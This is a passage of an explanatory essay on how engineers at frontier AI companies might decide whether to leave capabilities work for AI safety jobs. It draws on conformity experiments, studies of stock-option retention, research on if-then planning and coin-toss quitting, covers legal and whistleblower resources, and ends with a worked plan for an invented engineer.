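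### Engineers who thought about leaving

None of these three sources follows capabilities engineers who considered leaving for safety work. The programmes' surveys cover only people who had already applied to a programme, SignalFire counts people who stayed or left without asking what they had wanted to do, and Thomas-Walters's audit looks only at training programmes.

Researchers could separate a shortage of jobs from engineers' other reasons for staying by recording who received an offer. For example, if 100 engineers at frontier AI companies applied for safety jobs elsewhere and 18 moved, researchers would check how many of the other 82 had received an offer.

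| | Receive an offer | Accept it | Stay without an offer | Stay despite an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs are scarce | 20 | 18 | 80 | 2 |
| Jobs are available | 80 | 18 | 20 | 62 |

The same number of engineers leave in both rows. In the top row, safety organisations would attract many more engineers if they had more posts. In the bottom row, extra posts would attract few more, and researchers would need to ask the 62 who turned down an offer whether the reason was money, colleagues, belief in the company or the job itself.

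The study would still miss engineers who never applied. Some may have decided they do more good where they are, and others may have assumed nobody would hire them. Researchers could find these people only by asking staff inside the companies, anonymously enough that someone with unvested shares could answer honestly.

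## Steps said to help, and the evidence for them

There is plenty of advice on how to make leaving easier, but nobody seems to have tested it on engineers at frontier AI companies. The closest research is on students judging the length of lines, chief executives with stock options, and fans of the book *Freakonomics* who flipped a coin to decide whether to quit their jobs.

Much of the advice comes from 80,000 Hours, which tells people who join a frontier AI company to keep friends, money and intellectual influences outside the company and to "be ready to quit". The aim is to leave employees free to choose whether to stay.

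### Keeping friends and advisers outside the company

80,000 Hours warns employees against talking only to people whose incomes depend on the company's success. An engineer could follow this advice by regularly seeing a few friends who own no shares in the company. When she joins, she could also tell them what she believes, so that they can notice if her views change.

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known evidence that a single ally matters. In the experiments, a student sat with six to eight others and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were secretly working for the experimenter, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People normally get this task wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, but the 123 students who faced a unanimous group gave its wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time.

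When Asch gave the student one partner who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their previous level, or roughly 9 per cent. They also fell to 9 per cent when one person disagreed with the group but chose a line even further from the correct length. The group's unanimity mattered more than its size, since three opponents produced about as many errors as fifteen. An engineer on a small team that agrees about everything may therefore feel nearly as much pressure as she would from a whole department.

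The partner in Asch's experiment was in the room and answered aloud, so Asch's results support having a colleague who will disagree in the same meeting more directly than they support having an outside friend. In another version, the partner answered truthfully for six rounds and then left for an appointment. The student's errors rose afterwards, but less than when the partner stayed and began agreeing with the group. Students whose partner switched sides gave in about as often as people who had never had a partner.

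If a worried engineer's closest sceptical colleague resigns, she loses an ally but may keep some of the confidence he gave her. She may lose more of it if he stays and announces that the company was right all along. A friend outside the company is some protection against both.

She may also misjudge how much other people influence her. All the students who gave in underestimated how often they had done so, and those who had a partner denied that he was the reason they held out. That is a good reason for her to give a friend a written record of her views.

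Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), repeated the experiment with students in Bern, using five actors and no ally. They analysed 202 people. Those who were not paid for correct answers went along with the group's error 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those who earned one Swiss franc per correct answer. Money may have the opposite effect at an AI company, because an engineer who decides that her work is harmful may have to give up millions of dollars.

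Franzen and Mader also asked about political opinions, which are more like opinions about AI risk. The share of students who said that Swiss trade unions should have more power was 72 per cent when the actors said so and 29 per cent when the actors said the opposite. Across five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. The gap combines pressure in both directions, and the students may have kept their real opinions to themselves, so it doesn't mean that 38 per cent of them changed their minds.

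Readers can easily take too bleak a lesson from this research. About 68 per cent of the answers given under pressure in Asch's experiments were independent, according to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their findings. But the students in those experiments faced strangers, while an engineer's colleagues are part of the engineer's own group. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a study from Bosnia and Herzegovina in which people conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

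The biggest difference is that Asch's students could see the right answer, whereas an engineer cannot see the probability of catastrophe, and her colleagues may know things she doesn't. The safety community can be unanimous too, so at least one of her outside advisers should disagree with it.

### Living below the salary

80,000 Hours advises employees to avoid a financial position that would make it very hard to switch jobs. The simplest way for an engineer to do this is to live on about what a safety job would pay and save the rest. It is safer to keep the savings out of her employer's shares, which could fall in value just when a crisis at the company makes her want to leave.

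No study here tested whether saving makes people more likely to leave. The relevant research is about how shares and options keep people from leaving. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) used data from many workplaces to examine departures after companies granted stock options to a broad group of staff. During the three years the options typically took to vest, the share of staff leaving each year fell by about 2 percentage points. In the following year, 87 per cent of that reduction reversed.

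At a company with 1,000 employees, this would keep about 60 people from leaving during the three years, but about 52 more than usual would leave in the fourth, so the options mostly delayed departures. The effect appeared only when the stock market had risen since the grant, which suggests that people were staying for the money.

Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, used records of individual employees and found that the quit rate among option holders rose by 88 to 239 per cent shortly after a vesting date. They estimated that the options had delayed these departures by three to five months.

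Those employees probably had much less at stake than an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic. The sums are more comparable in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, a study of chief executives. An accounting change prompted 720 companies to drop the vesting periods on their options, so a chief executive who left could keep an extra $1.5 million, about what OpenAI's average employee received in share-based pay in 2025. The rate at which chief executives left voluntarily rose from 6 to 19 per cent.

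If the money caused the whole rise, about 13 in every 100 chief executives had been staying because of it. Another 81 stayed even when they could have taken it with them. Chief executives are an unusual group, and some may have been close to retirement, but the result suggests that large unvested holdings keep some people from leaving and do not explain why most stay.

Savings can make up for a lower salary, but an engineer who leaves still loses her unvested shares, however much she has saved. She may also be tempted to wait until the next vesting date, but with monthly vesting there is always another one, and a company can keep adding grants. If she decides to wait, she should choose a calendar date and stick to it.

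### Writing down what would make her leave

Joe Carlsmith said before he joined Anthropic that losing his freedom to write would be a strong reason to leave. Forum users have suggested that other employees go further and publicly commit to "red lines" that would make them resign. Joe Rogero worries that no single event will seem alarming enough for insiders to act on, which is a reason for them to choose their red lines in advance.

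Psychologists call a plan of this kind an implementation intention. For example, someone whose goal is to exercise more might plan, "If it is Tuesday and I have finished work, I will go straight to the gym." Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that such a plan creates a strong mental link between a situation and a response, so the situation prompts the person to act.

In tests, these plans have helped people reach their goals. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a 2006 review by Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a normal distribution, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of those without one. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) extended the analysis to 642 tests and found effects from 0.27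 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. By the same calculation, the average planner did better than between 61 and 75 per cent of non-planners. Plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and were highly motivated to reach the goal.

A worried engineer may not meet that last condition, since she may want both to leave and to stay. Resigning is also a single, expensive act, whereas much of this research concerns everyday goals such as eating better. The research gives her reason to expect that a plan will help her act on a decision, but it doesn't show whether she chose the right conditions for her plan.

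She can improve her odds by choosing events that she could recognise on the day and first steps that she could take within hours.

| Hard to act on | Easier to act on |
|---|---|
| If the company becomes reckless, I will leave. | If it releases a model without a safeguard that its published policy requires, I will phone my adviser that evening and ask for a transfer the next morning. |
| If my work becomes too harmful, I will do something else. | If my manager moves me from safety work to capabilities work, I will object in writing that day and start applying for other jobs within a week. |

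Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause would have been an easy event to recognise. An engineer who had named it in advance as a reason to act would have had to do so, or explain to herself why it no longer mattered. Without a plan, she could have read the announcement, felt uneasy and gone back to work.

She might have had a good explanation, because a condition that seemed sensible two years ago can turn out to be a mistake. She can allow for this by reviewing her conditions at a fixed time, such as every January, with someone outside the company. Between reviews, she should not change a condition just because the company has met it.

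### Trying the work before resigning

80,000 Hours suggests that researchers and engineers may be able to spend some of their working time with a safety-focused research group. It recommends this mainly as a way for them to keep their own values, but an engineer would also find out whether she likes safety work and is good at it.

Herminia Ibarra, who studies careers and organisations, makes a broader case for experimenting in her 2003 book *Working Identity*. She followed 39 managers and professionals who had changed careers or were trying to. She found that they usually worked out what they wanted by taking on small projects, meeting people in other fields and revising their idea of themselves as they went, rather than by thinking it through first and then carrying out a plan. An engineer who is waiting to be certain that she is "really" a safety researcher may therefore need to try some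 safety work first.

In *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Ebaugh, a former nun, described how people leave important roles. She interviewed 185 people who had done so, including divorced people and former nuns, doctors and police officers. She identified four stages: people began to have doubts, looked for alternatives, reached a turning point and then had to build an identity as someone who used to be something else. Many went through an uncomfortable period after giving up the old role, when they did not yet feel at home in a new one. The transition was easier for people who had already made friends or tried out activities in the life they were moving to.

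Jacob Coxon seems to have been in such a period in the months after he left Anthropic. Ebaugh's stages also help explain why a small event can finally make someone resign. By then the person may have had doubts for years, and the event gives them a reason they can explain to others.

Both books rely on interviews, and neither compares people who tried the new work first with similar people who simply resigned, so they can't show how much the trial helped. People who have changed careers may also remember the process as tidier than it was. Still, the advice to try the work first fits these engineers fairly well, because someone who has worked only on pretraining can't know from reading papers whether she would be good at testing models for dangerous capabilities.

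A trial of safety work should help an engineer decide whether to leave. She might ask an outside group to give her a real problem and tell her honestly, after three months, whether it would hire her. She would learn less from spending a weekend reproducing a published result, but she could start sooner. If her company will transfer her to a safety team, she can try the work without losing any shares, though she won't learn what it is like to work without the company's models and computing power.

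An engineer needs her employer's written permission before she does anything for an outside group. Her contract probably restricts outside work and gives the company rights to inventions related to its business. Safety research is close enough to that business that even an unpaid weekend project could cause a dispute.

### When she still cannot decide

The economist Steven Levitt's advice to anyone who cannot decide was to "choose the action that represents a change" (*Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo*, 2020).

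His advice comes from an experiment described in *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2020). Levitt set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant leaving things as they were. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, of which 2,186 were about quitting a job. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later.

The coin toss apparently changed few people's decisions about whether to quit. Those who got heads were about 6 percentage points more likely to have quit after two months than those who got tails, and 7 points more likely after six months.

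Levitt used this small difference to estimate how quitting affected happiness. Because the coin toss was random, the two groups should have been alike beforehand. If the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did, the effect of quitting is the difference in happiness between the groups divided by the difference in the share who quit. His six-month figures imply that the heads group was about 0.364 points happier on a ten-point scale. Dividing that by 0.07, the difference in the share who quit, gives an effect of 5.2 points for people whose decision the coin changed.

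That is a very large improvement, but the estimate is highly imprecise, with a standard error of 2.3 and a plausible range of about 0.7 to 9.7 points. After two months the estimate was 0.9, with a standard error of 1.8, which is consistent with no effect.

The division also magnifies any other effect the coin had. If heads cheered people up by 0.1 points just by encouraging them, whether or not they quit, the difference due to quitting would be 0.264 points, and the estimated effect would fall to 3.8.

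Levitt acknowledged that his participants were highly unusual. Most had come through media connected with *Freakonomics*, which he co-wrote, and they tended to be young, male and well educated. They had also chosen to consult a coin about a major decision. He thought this made them more willing to obey the coin than other people would be, but he was less sure how it affected the estimates of happiness.

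Young, well-educated men are also common in AI engineering, so the sample may be closer to this case than it first appears. A bigger problem is that Levitt measured whether people were happier, while a worried engineer also wants to know whether the world will be safer. His participants also didn't generally lose millions of dollars in unvested shares by quitting.

The study is more useful as a warning that people may not carry out changes they feel sure they will make. Among participants who had been certain they would make a change, only about 80 per cent of those who got heads had done so within two months, and fewer than half of those who got tails. Participants as a whole had also made fewer changes than they had predicted at that point, but the gap had closed by six months. An engineer who is sure she will resign by spring may not have done so by then, so she could ask a friend to check.

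If an engineer is still evenly torn between staying and leaving when the date she set arrives, she could choose a reversible change, such as a transfer to a safety team or a period of unpaid leave. This follows Levitt's advice without making her give up her remaining shares because of a coin toss.

### Lawyers, confidential help and money

An engineer should see an employment lawyer before she gives notice. Some people leaving OpenAI in 2024 had only seven days to sign their exit papers, which left little time to find a lawyer and understand the terms. She should hire and pay the lawyer herself, because the company's lawyers represent the company.

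The lawyer can tell her which promises she has already made and what the company can ask her to sign. If she holds options, she needs to know how long she has to buy the shares after leaving. American companies often allow 90 days, and she may owe a lot of tax on shares she can't yet sell. If she is in the United States on an H-1B work visa, she normally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Having the next job ready then matters much more for her than it did for Coxon or Shaya Zarkesh.

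An engineer who has seen something worrying could use Third Opinion, a service created by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, to find out whether the problem is as serious as she thinks before she risks her job over it. The service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. Psst, another nonprofit, lets technology workers deposit information in an encrypted store and looks for others with similar concerns, so that they don't have to come forward alone. An engineer should still ask her own lawyer what she may share, because using a secure website does not change the terms of her contract.

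80,000 Hours offers free individual career advice calls, and its advisers can sometimes help people find jobs or funding. On its page for staff at frontier AI companies, 80,000 Hours tells them that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon". That may be true, but it also encourages them to act quickly, and a person deciding whether to give up several million dollars should be careful with anyone who says that time is short. In its favour, 80,000 Hours also recommends some jobs inside the companies.

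Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, has offered grants for career development and transition, which can cover self-study or a period of exploration between jobs. Funders open and close such programmes, so an engineer can't count on a grant until she has one. She may also find it hard to explain why she needs one if she has sold $1 million of shares. The grants are more useful to someone whose wealth is all in shares she can't sell, or who joined too recently to own any.

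A transition grant replaces some of a salary for a while and makes no attempt to replace lost shares.

### A plan for one engineer

Hanna is an invented engineer who makes pretraining more efficient at a frontier AI company in San Francisco. She suspects that her work does more harm than good. Her unvested shares are worth $3 million and vest evenly over the next two years. She takes home $20,000 a month and spends $14,000. A safety nonprofit would pay her about $9,000 a month after tax.

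In January she sees a lawyer and chooses two people to talk to. One is a university friend who owns no AI shares and thinks the safety community exaggerates. The other is a teammate who shares her doubts. She gives both a page stating what she believes and what would change her mind. She also cuts her spending to $10,000 a month and saves the difference.

| | January | End of June |
|---|---|---|
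| Savings outside the company | $150,000 | $210,000 |
| Monthly spending | $14,000 | $10,000 |
| How long her savings would last with no job | 11 months | 21 months |
| How long they would last on the nonprofit's salary | 30 months | 17½ years |

On the nonprofit's salary, her savings last *S* ÷ (*c* − *w*) months, where *S* is her savings, *c* is her monthly spending and *w* is her new monthly pay. Cutting her spending helps far more than the extra $60,000 because it reduces the monthly gap from $5,000 to $1,000. By the end of June she can afford to take the job, although $2.25 million of her shares have not vested.

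Her manager agrees in writing that she can spend Fridays from March to May with a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. She builds a faster system for running the tests and enjoys the work. She also writes down a rule for herself: "If I have a safety job offer on 30 June and still think my present work is harmful, I will leave pretraining by 15 July."

In June, the nonprofit offers her a job, and her own company invites her to join a team that monitors its models for attempts to evade human control. Either move would take her off capabilities work, so she compares what she would add to safety work in each job. She asks both employers what would happen if she said no, and uses the same calculation as for replaceability.

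| | Work she would do | Chance of filling the job without her | Work a replacement would do | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 100 | 100 per cent | 90 | 10 |
| Company's monitoring team | 80 | 50 per cent | 60 | 50 |

She would do more at the nonprofit, but it has another candidate who is nearly as good. The monitoring team needs someone who understands the company's training systems and might not find one. On these figures, she should stay at the company and move to the monitoring team.

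Hanna has a financial stake of 2.25 million in that answer, so she asks her university friend to look for flaws in it. He doubts the company's claim that it might not fill the post. They recalculate assuming it certainly would, and she still adds 20 units of work there, compared with 10 at the nonprofit. He then asks whether the nonprofit's other candidate is really that good. If that person would do only 40 units, Hanna would add 60 by leaving, and the nonprofit would be the better choice. She phones its director, who says the other candidate has already done similar work at a government institute and has agreed to take the job if Hanna declines.

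She also asks herself what she would do if she had no unvested shares. She thinks she would still choose the monitoring team, but she worries that the company might later send her back to pretraining. If there were a 30 per cent chance of this happening almost immediately, and she then added nothing to safety work, her expected contribution would fall from 50 to 35. That is still more than 10, but it leaves out the harm she would do by returning to capabilities work.

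Hanna transfers on 10 July. She keeps her Friday contacts at the nonprofit, still lives on $10,000 a month and gives her friend a new page to keep. She has written on it that if she is moved back to capabilities work, she will refuse that day and resign within a month unless the company reverses the decision.
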